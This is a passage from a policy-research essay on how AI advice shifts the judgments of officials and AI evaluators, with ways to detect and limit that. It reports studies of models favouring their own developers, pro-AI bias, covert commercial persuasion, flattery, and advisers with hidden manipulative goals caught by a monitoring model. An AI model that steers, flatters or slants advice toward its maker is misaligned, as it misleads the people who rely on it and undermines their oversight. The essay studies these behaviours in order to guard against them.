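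One of the earlier studies found that participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, but the civil servants did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent Dutch scandal over a discriminatory algorithm had made the civil servants more alert. If so, public attention can make officials more careful with algorithmic advice, at least on the problem that drew the attention.

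These studies imply that attributing a prediction to an algorithm makes it little more persuasive. But they do not measure how firmly the participants held their views, and the algorithm gave a prediction with no argument for it. A chatbot can answer an official's objections and supply 25 claims in support of a deadline, which may affect a weakly held belief much more than a score alone would.

### Staff, procedures and opposing lobbyists

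The main objection to applying these results to government is that officials, unlike participants in persuasion experiments, rarely decide alone. Staff check their facts, lawyers review the text, and opposing lobbyists point out errors. Federal agencies must also publish proposed rules, invite comments and consider them before making the rules final.

Public comments carry specialised knowledge and affect rules. Spangher and colleagues estimate that about 30 percent of commenters bring such knowledge. Agencies agreed fully with 25 percent of the comments they answered, agreed partly with 11 percent, and disagreed with 35 percent. They took wording directly from about 11 percent of the comments that the researchers linked to changed provisions, and from 26 percent of those linked to added provisions.

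These figures support the objection, because they show agencies listening to outsiders who might correct a mistake. They also support McCarty's concern, because a well-prepared commenter can supply the wording of a provision when the agency has no firm view on it. However, similar wording does not prove influence, since the agency may already have planned the change.

Officials also trust some sources more than others. In an experiment reported in *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions* (Vivalt, Coville and KC, 2024), policymakers choosing between programmes would accept an effect on school enrolment 5.4 percentage points smaller if a local expert recommended the programme. Most programmes have a total effect smaller than that. A respected local expert might therefore outweigh an AI's argument. On a new subject such as AI incidents, there may be no such expert, or the expert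 may have used the same AI.

Legislators rely on each other in a similar way. The Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* describes research on legislators who joined a new committee in the middle of a term. Their usual allies began to vote with them more often on bills in that committee's area, apparently because the new members now knew more about it. A committee member who sees through a misleading argument therefore protects these allies from it, but one who is persuaded can sway the votes of allies who never heard the argument.

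A group's decision can shift when only one member changes their mind. Suppose five officials prefer deadlines of 2, 3, 3, 10 and 15 days, and the group adopts the middle value, which is 3. One of the two who prefer 3 days consults an AI that recommends 15 and gives its recommendation a weight of 0.4, about the average in the forecasting experiment with a personal AI. That official now prefers 7.8 days. The five preferences become 2, 3, 7.8, 10 and 15, so the group's deadline rises from 3 days to about 8. The new deadline would be the same if all five officials had consulted the AI and given it that weight.

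The outcome in this example depends on the other four people's views. If four of the five had started at 3 days, one person's change of mind would have had no effect. Colleagues and procedures are therefore a good defence when most people involved have a view of their own, but a poor one when opinion is evenly divided and the person in the middle has the weakest view, or when everyone defers to a single colleague.

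Opposing lobbyists also have to show up. A company may spend months arguing for a particular revenue threshold, while a group that represents the public has to choose which of hundreds of bills to work on. Legislators can therefore hold a hearing with extensive procedure and still hear only one side.

### AI in the writing of rules

Some officials no longer have to seek out AI advice, because their agencies are starting to build AI into their work. According to the news organisation ProPublica, a presenter told more than 100 employees of the US Department of Transportation that Google's Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work of writing regulations. Engadget's *Trump admin reportedly plans to use AI to write federal regulations* reports that the department has already used AI to draft an unpublished aviation rule. One department official said a draft should take no more than 20 minutes.

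AI influences policy differently when it drafts a rule than when it discusses one, because a draft has to include specific numbers even if nobody has thought about them. If a draft gives companies 30 days to report a fault, a reviewer who firmly believes the limit should be 72 hours will change it, but one with no firm view may not look for a reason to do so when the draft took 20 minutes and another is waiting. The experiments on biased writing assistants suggest that the reviewer's opinion could then move toward the draft, though participants in those experiments wrote the text themselves with the AI's help rather than reviewing a finished draft.

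Agencies also use AI tools to help analyse public comments. Spangher and colleagues count at least seven federal agencies that report doing so. When a rule draws 10,000 comments, an official may read only the AI's summary. Every sentence in that summary can be accurate, and it can still leave out the one comment that would have changed the official's mind, without the commenter ever finding out.

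People outside government can use the same tools to write comments. This may help someone with relevant experience but no legal training explain a problem clearly, but it could also hide organised campaigns. Agencies and researchers can spot a traditional campaign because thousands of people submit nearly the same text, and Spangher and colleagues grouped such comments by similarity. An AI can word each comment differently, so the same method would count one campaign as thousands of separate opinions.

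These uses may eventually connect, with one AI writing comments, another summarising them and a third revising the rule. ProPublica reports that an official at the Federal Transit Administration expects people to fall back into an oversight role, monitoring "AI-to-AI interactions". Those overseers would have to notice a questionable threshold without having worked through the reasons for it, which is when their own view of it is likely to be weakest.

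### Which way models lean

The widespread use of AI in government would matter less for policy if different models erred in different directions. Several studies have looked for consistent leanings. Spangher and colleagues asked models how proposed federal rules should change and compared the answers with real comments from different groups. Most models' answers overlapped most with comments from government bodies and industry, and least with those from labour unions. Overlap reached as high as 68 percent with government commenters' claims and fell as low as 26 percent with those of unions.

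Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group did not solve the problem. The models' feedback was also more general than people's, with fewer citations and less evidence from personal experience. Only 18 to 30 percent of it matched anything people had said. An official who asked a model to predict the objections to a draft could therefore miss the specific ones. The measure does not assess which group was right, so overlap with industry is not in itself an error.

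Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models favor AI. When they asked models for advice on investments, study, careers and start-ups, most of the recommendation lists included AI, usually in first place. The models also overestimated salaries for AI jobs more than for similar jobs outside AI. Changing only the job title to an AI-related one raised the predicted salary by about 10 percent.

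A regulator might ask a model to estimate the economic benefits from AI that would be lost under a rule. If the model overestimated those lost benefits by 10 percent, a rule with a true cost of $100 million would appear to cost $110 million. If the rule's estimated safety benefits were $105 million, it would fail a cost-benefit test that it should pass. Trabelsi and colleagues did not ask about regulation, so it is an open question whether the same leaning appears in such estimates.

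In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether models protect the reputation of the companies that made them. They asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 differently worded requests. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI discussed their own company's controversies more favourably than other companies' models did, after allowing for how favourable each model was in general. The researchers found no evidence of this in models from Google, Meta or Alibaba.

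Finke and Casper measure partiality on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 would mean that a model is always favourable to its own company and always unfavourable to others. They estimated 0.15 for xAI, but point out that no usable model could come near 1, so the number may make the effect look smaller than it is. In one of the policy requests, a DeepSeek model was given an article about OpenAI's allegation that DeepSeek had improperly collected its data, and answered that the allegation alone was no reason to regulate DeepSeek more. The researchers chose that answer because it was unusually favourable.

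Models do not favour their developers on every question. *Value Leakage (2026)* asked models how likely it was that language models would lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most things people can. Each request included a social media post that tagged one of several companies. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, gave the same probability whether or not the post tagged OpenAI. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a probability about 4 percent lower when the post tagged Google. A model may play down its developer's controversies and still give neutral forecasts, so an official cannot assume that test results for one kind of question apply to another.

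A leaning is also not evidence that a company intended it. Finke and Casper consider that developers may have produced the behaviour deliberately or by accident, or that the model may have developed a goal of its own. For example, training a model to describe a company's products accurately might also make it more lenient about the company's mistakes. The effect on an official who reads the answer is the same in each case.

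Even a small bias can matter when many officials use the same assistant. Suppose a fair reading of the evidence supports a deadline of 8 days, but the assistant recommends 10. An official who gives its advice a weight of 0.4 will choose a deadline 0.8 days longer than with fair advice. Many lobbyists have a larger effect, but lobbyists for different groups push in different directions, so their effects partly cancel out. The assistant moves every official who relies on it in the same direction, and those with the weakest views move furthest.

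## How to detect and limit unwanted shifts

Suppose an official switches from supporting the 72-hour deadline to supporting a 15-day one after talking with an AI. The AI may have misled them with a few unrepresentative cases, or it may have pointed out California's 24-hour rule for the most urgent incidents. The official's position shifts equally far in both cases. A safeguard that prevented all such shifts would also prevent people from learning from AI, so a better aim is for people to change their views more in response to correct advice than incorrect advice.

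*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes this aim as appropriate reliance, the ability to tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. People over-rely on AI when they accept incorrect advice and under-rely when they reject correct advice. A simple measure is discernment, the weight people give to correct advice minus the weight they give to incorrect advice.

### Two teams with the same average

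The table shows two invented teams of evaluators who receive equal amounts of correct and incorrect advice.

| | Weight given to correct advice | Weight given to incorrect advice | Average weight | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Team B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Suppose two teams get advice from an AI. Whenever the AI and a team disagree, one of them is exactly right and the other is 10 points off, and each is right half the time. Both teams therefore start with an average error of 5 points. After the advice, Team A is 6 points off when the AI is right and 4 points off when it is wrong, so its average error is still 5. Team B is 4 points off when the AI is right and 2 points off when it is wrong, so its average error falls to 3. Only Team B became more accurate, although both teams moved an average of 4 points toward the AI's answer. Researchers can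 detect this difference by measuring responses to good and bad advice separately, as past studies have often done, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025).

The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* resembled Team A. They gave the AI's suggestion about half the weight in their final estimates, and they shifted toward it whether that made their first estimate better or worse. They shifted more under time pressure.

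Accuracy can also rise without people getting better at telling correct advice from wrong advice. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right in 75 percent of trials. With a richer display of its advice, participants followed correct advice more often (77.4 percent of the time, compared with 67.8), but they also followed wrong advice more often (64.6 percent, compared with 56.2). The share of trials in which they followed correct advice or rejected wrong advice rose from about 62 to 67 percent because most of the advice was correct. If the AI had been right only half the time, that share would have been about 56 percent with either display.

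### A test for unwanted shifts

An organisation that wants to know how AI affects its staff has to compare their judgments under different conditions, because asking people whether an AI has influenced them is not a reliable test. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), only 22.3 percent of participants reported noticing any bias when a chatbot actively promoted sponsored products.

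To test for shifts, each evaluator writes down an estimate, how sure they are of it, and their main reasons before anyone consults the AI. Without the first estimate, a reviewer can't tell whether an evaluator whose final answer matches the AI's was influenced by it or already agreed. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that researchers cannot infer reliance when the first judgment and the advice agree. The confidence rating is needed because an AI can make people more or less sure without changing their answer. The reasons help a reviewer see what changed. If an evaluator's final reasons all come from the AI's analysis, the reviewer can check those claims first.

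The organisation then has evaluators judge some cases without AI, as a control group. It should choose these cases at random, because evaluators who choose for themselves might consult the AI mainly on the hardest cases.

The AI should argue for a higher risk in half of the cases with AI and for a lower risk in the other half. In Velez and colleagues' study of basic income, the AI similarly argued against each person's existing position. The covert assistant had a larger effect on opponents of basic income (0.057 standard deviations) than on supporters (0.022), but the open conversation had a larger effect on supporters (0.42, compared with 0.22). Testing only one direction would have given a misleading picture of how persuasive the AI was.

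Slanted analyses could do harm if evaluators used them to decide whether to release a model, so this part of the test should use old or practice cases. The organisers should tell participants afterwards which analyses were slanted.

Finally, the organisation compares the judgments with what turned out to be true. Each disagreement between a person and the AI falls into one of four groups: the person was right and kept their judgment, was right but adopted the AI's, was wrong and adopted the AI's, or was wrong and kept their own. The correct answer to a risk estimate may never be known, so some of the practice cases should have known answers. For example, researchers could train one model to have a dangerous capability and another to lack it.

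The choice of a reporting deadline has no correct answer of this kind. An agency can still check the factual claims behind an official's choice, such as how many early incident reports turn out to be wrong. It can also check whether the official makes the same choice after hearing the strongest argument for the other side.

### How many judgments the test needs

Suppose an agency wants to know whether a new procedure reduces the average weight its staff give to incorrect advice from 0.40 to 0.25. Individual weights vary widely, with a standard deviation (SD) of 0.35. The agency wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at the 5 percent level. The number of judgments it needs in each group is

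n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / difference²

where 1.96 comes from the 5 percent level and 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of detection. This gives 2 × 7.85 × 0.1225 / 0.0225, or about 86 judgments with the procedure and 86 without it. Halving the difference to be detected would quadruple the number.

The formula assumes that the judgments are independent, but judgments by the same person tend to be alike. If each evaluator makes 9 judgments and any two of them have a correlation of 0.2, the required number of judgments grows by a factor of 1 + 8 × 0.2, or 2.6. The agency would then need about 224 judgments from 25 evaluators per group.

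Testing discernment takes even more data, because the agency has to measure responses to both correct and incorrect advice. Detecting a 0.15 change in the gap between those responses would take about 171 independent judgments in each of four groups, or 684 in total. Few evaluation teams could collect that many alone, so several organisations might have to share a set of practice cases.

### Forming a view first

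Writing down a view before seeing the AI's answer may itself be a safeguard, since it gives the evaluator something to compare the advice with, but the evidence is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which steps like this made people less likely to accept an AI's mistakes on single questions. It also cites a study of psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, in which three such steps failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced.

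Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested with 70 physicians whether it matters if the physician or the AI gives a diagnosis first. Physicians who gave their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's scored 82 percent, and those who saw the AI's first scored 85 percent, a difference that chance could explain. Physicians without AI scored 75 percent. Because the AI was usually right, the trial could not show whether forming a view first protects people from bad advice.

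In the same trial, when physicians entered their three diagnoses first, all three appeared in the AI's supposedly independent analysis in 48 percent of sampled cases, compared with 3 percent when the AI went first. An evaluator who wants an independent second opinion should therefore keep the first estimate where the AI cannot read it.

Forming a view first added about a minute per case in this trial. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the steps that most reduce over-reliance are also often the ones users find frustrating or cumbersome.

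### Hearing the opposing case

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two AIs argue for opposite answers, and a person judges which answer is right. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) compared debate with a single AI adviser that argued for one side, chosen at random. The study had 68 judges assess factual claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent after debates, but went from 61.4 to 60.0 percent after conversations with the single adviser.

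Debate made the greatest difference for judges who had been least sure of their first answer:

| Judges with low initial confidence | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers they corrected | 53.6% | 61.5% |
| Right answers they gave up | 40.7% | 11.8% |

After talking with the single adviser, judges with high initial confidence gave up 26.7 percent of their right answers, and unsure judges gave up a larger share, as the main prediction implies. With debate, the two groups gave up about the same share. Unsure judges also corrected at least as many of their mistakes with debate as with the single adviser, so the protection did not come from stubbornness. However, the single adviser was a harsh comparison because it argued for the wrong answer half the time, which an ordinary assistant would not do on most questions.

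In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found a similar result on unfamiliar subjects in science and technology, which are closer to technical judgments. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while accuracy stayed at about 50 percent with a single adviser. Some of that gain may reflect the debate group's unusually low starting accuracy, since guessing would have produced 50 percent.

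Combining several judges helped more. Accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent when small groups read a debate and voted without discussing it, with each vote weighted by the person's confidence. Discussion did not improve accuracy further. This suggests that an evaluation team could collect estimates privately before meeting, which would also stop one persuaded colleague from swaying the others.

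Replacing the human judges with AI is riskier. Debate made GPT-5.2 more accurate but appeared to make Claude Sonnet 4 less accurate. When copies of the same model discussed their verdicts, those in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, whereas in panels of different models they gave up wrong answers more often.

Debate is also slow, at about 11 minutes per claim in Rahman and colleagues' study. It suits questions with a factual answer. Two AIs could help an official find out how often early reports are wrong, but the official would still have to decide how many wrong reports to accept in exchange for an earlier warning.

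### A second model that watches the conversation

In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) gave people a second AI that read their conversation with an AI adviser and privately warned them of possible manipulation. The 120 participants made decisions about hiring, file access, business strategy and investment. An adviser with a hidden goal succeeded 65.4 percent of the time without the second AI and 30.4 percent of the time with it, even though the second AI was weaker than the adviser.

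The warnings also put people off good advice. When the adviser was honest, participants made the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often with the second model present. If a manipulated decision and a missed piece of good advice do equal damage, the second model is worth having only when at least one adviser in five is dishonest, because 35.0 × 0.2 is about equal to 8.6 × 0.8. If a manipulated decision does ten times as much damage, the threshold falls to about one in forty.

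The second model did worst on hiring, where it too often wrongly flagged discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering. This is a concern for technical judgments because many of them involve trade-offs. The model could also wrongly flag a fair account of the burden that a 72-hour deadline puts on companies.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested a similar tool with 150 people who planned a trip and prepared a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes manipulated them. Warnings at the moment of manipulation reduced the share of the chatbot's recommendations they followed from 71.7 to 53.7 percent. Teaching people about the tactics beforehand had no clear effect, and making them write a response to each warning had no clear benefit.

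Most participants never reported a manipulative message, even with the warnings, so they resisted some of the steering without identifying it. Flattery was particularly hard to spot. Participants flagged 4 percent of the flattering messages but followed 77 percent of the recommendations that came with them.

### Checking claims and learning the subject

Checking an AI's sources can expose false claims, but it takes time. Costello and colleagues counted about 12 checkable claims per conversation that bore directly on the conspiracy theory. At five minutes each, checking them would take about an hour. The researchers used another AI with web access to rate the claims, which is much faster.

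Neither method reliably catches a misleading selection of true claims, so an evaluator should also ask what an AI's account leaves out, such as the total number of incident reports or the results of other runs of the same test.

People who know a subject are better able to question an AI's advice about it, but they still often err when the AI is wrong. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), trained tutors and members of the public judged tutoring decisions with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. When the AI gave only a verdict, and it was wrong, the tutors were wrong 66.0 percent of the time and the public 75.5 percent.

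Expertise can also make people too resistant to advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) reviews evidence that experts tend to discount advice even when it is better than their own judgment. For instance, experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis. An organisation that trains its staff should therefore check that they still accept good advice afterwards.

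Conversations with AI may be a poor substitute for training in how to spot misinformation. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed 67 people for a month as they judged whether news items were real and discussed them with an AI. The conversations corrected false beliefs but did not give people a lasting ability to spot false items themselves.

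Outside auditors could do some of the checking for everyone by putting the same few hundred policy questions to an assistant in different wordings, fact-checking the answers, and recording which arguments and groups' objections it leaves out. This is the only safeguard here that directly addresses a leaning shared by every official who uses the same assistant. But an audit covers one version of a model, and developers update their models often. It also measures what the assistant writes, which may differ from what officials come to believe.

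### Warnings about AI

A short warning is the simplest safeguard. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed some participants a four-sentence warning before they talked with an AI about politics. It explained that AI models make honest mistakes, that someone can instruct them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning reduced the AI's influence by 48.1 percent. Also telling participants which side the AI would argue for had no detectable further effect.

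The estimate depends on how the results are combined. The average reduction was only about 2 points on a 100-point scale. People who saw no warning moved an estimated 8.4 points, but that figure is very uncertain. People saw the warning just once, immediately before the conversation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research showing that people stop paying attention to repeated warnings, and an official who uses an assistant every day would see the same warning hundreds of times. A research review covered in TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* (2026) also found that warning labels may be a weak safeguard when an organisation provides the AI adviser.

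The warning did not significantly reduce people's general trust in AI, which Orchinik and Rand take as a sign that its effect was at least partly specific to persuasion. But in both experiments the AI was trying to persuade people on contested political questions, with reasonable arguments on each side. The researchers did not test whether the warning would also make people resist an AI that was correcting a mistake.

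A different kind of warning did have that effect. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, instructed to remain truthful, tried to change their minds. Some participants first read that ChatGPT was biased against their party. They argued back more, and the conversation changed their views 28 percent less. The share who fully reversed their view fell from 34.4 to 22.1 percent.

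The message about bias therefore protected beliefs that were probably wrong. Its effect did not depend on how much people said they knew about the topic, so it was not simply helping informed people use their knowledge.

More precise information about bias might do less harm. An official who knows that a model tends to defend its developer could be sceptical of what it says about the developer and still trust it on aviation accident reporting. DiGiuseppe and Robison cite a 2025 news report that the American government would require companies to measure political bias in AI they sell to federal agencies. Such measurements could provide this information if they cover the questions officials ask.

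### Inoculation

Inoculation prepares people for a misleading argument by showing them a weakened version of it along with a rebuttal. In *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation* (Szabó, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 65 people rated how certain they were of true claims about health. For some claims, they then practised rebutting weak objections with a chatbot. After that, they read a convincing but false article against the claim and rated their certainty again. Practice with the chatbot protected their certainty better than reading about the subject or writing a rebuttal alone.

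Rebutting false rumours may not require an expensive chatbot. *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) tested AI-written rebuttals on 5,432 American voters just before the 2024 election. The rebuttals reduced belief in false rumours about voter fraud, and the effect was still visible when the researchers contacted people again after the election. A plain article worked about as well as a chatbot, but few participants received the article, so the study could have missed a small difference.

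These studies measure how well people resist false claims. Measuring discernment also requires testing how they respond to true ones, because someone who rejects every claim would get a perfect score on false claims alone. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 33 experiments and found that inoculation games and videos helped people tell reliable news from unreliable news without making them more sceptical in general. But *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) tested a well-known inoculation game with Indian headlines and found no improvement in discernment.

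Inoculation also requires someone to know in advance which arguments are misleading. That is feasible for a false rumour about dead voters, but an agency that inoculated its staff against arguments for a 15-day reporting deadline would be taking a side. It could instead teach them to recognise a tactic that either side might use, such as listing striking examples without giving the total number of cases.

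### When a safeguard protects errors

A safeguard that makes people more certain without teaching them anything also makes their errors harder to correct. In the Bayesian example, a report that put a model's risk at 80 moved an unsure regulator from 30 to 44, but would have moved a very sure one by less than 1 point. A training course that made the unsure regulator feel that sure would help if the true risk were 30. If the true risk were 80, it would leave the regulator's estimate 49 points too low instead of 36.

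General scepticism has the same drawback. Suppose a warning halves the weight that Team B gives to all advice, from 0.6 to 0.3 for correct advice and from 0.2 to 0.1 for incorrect advice. Team B's average error then rises from 3 points to 4. The warning would help Team B only if the AI were right in less than a quarter of its disagreements with the team. Team A, which cannot tell good advice from bad, would benefit if the AI were right in less than half of them.

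*Spotting false news and doubting true news* describes a similar choice in research on misinformation. People who are too gullible need more scepticism, but people who already reject too much true information need more trust in reliable sources. Before choosing a safeguard, an organisation needs to find out which problem its staff have, and it can do so only by giving them both correct and incorrect advice.

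Another check is to quiz people on the subject before and after training. If their confidence rises but their scores do not, the training has probably made them harder to correct.

### What suits an evaluation team and a public agency

| Safeguard | Main cost | Better suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Private first estimate | About a minute per case | Both |
| AI debate | About 11 minutes per claim | Evaluation teams, for disputed findings |
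| Second model | Puts people off some good advice | Evaluation teams with reason to distrust an AI |
| Checking claims | About an hour for 12 claims | Evaluation teams |
| Learning the subject | Weeks of staff time, and experts may reject good advice | Both, for staff who specialise |
| General warning | Almost no time, but may also block corrections | Agencies, for occasional users |
| Inoculation against a tactic | Preparing and testing the material | Agencies |
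| Outside audit | High, and repeated for each new model | Agencies |

An evaluation team makes many numerical judgments, and its members can usually follow the evidence behind an AI's analysis, so the team can routinely record its estimates and score them against practice cases. The team may also have particular reason to distrust an AI, for instance when the model summarising the test results comes from the company whose product is being tested. Using a second model from another developer could then be worthwhile despite its false alarms.

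A public agency makes fewer judgments of each kind, and hundreds of its staff may use one assistant for unrelated tasks. They cannot spend an hour checking every answer, so it makes more sense for the agency to pay for one audit of the assistant and reserve the slower methods for numbers that will go into a rule. When setting a reporting deadline, for example, two officials could each write down their preferred deadline and their reasons before opening the assistant, then ask it for the strongest argument against their choice.

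The agency can also let the public check the AI's work, a safeguard that most evaluation teams lack. If it publishes an AI-written summary of the comments on a proposed rule before finalizing the rule, commenters whose objections are missing can say so.
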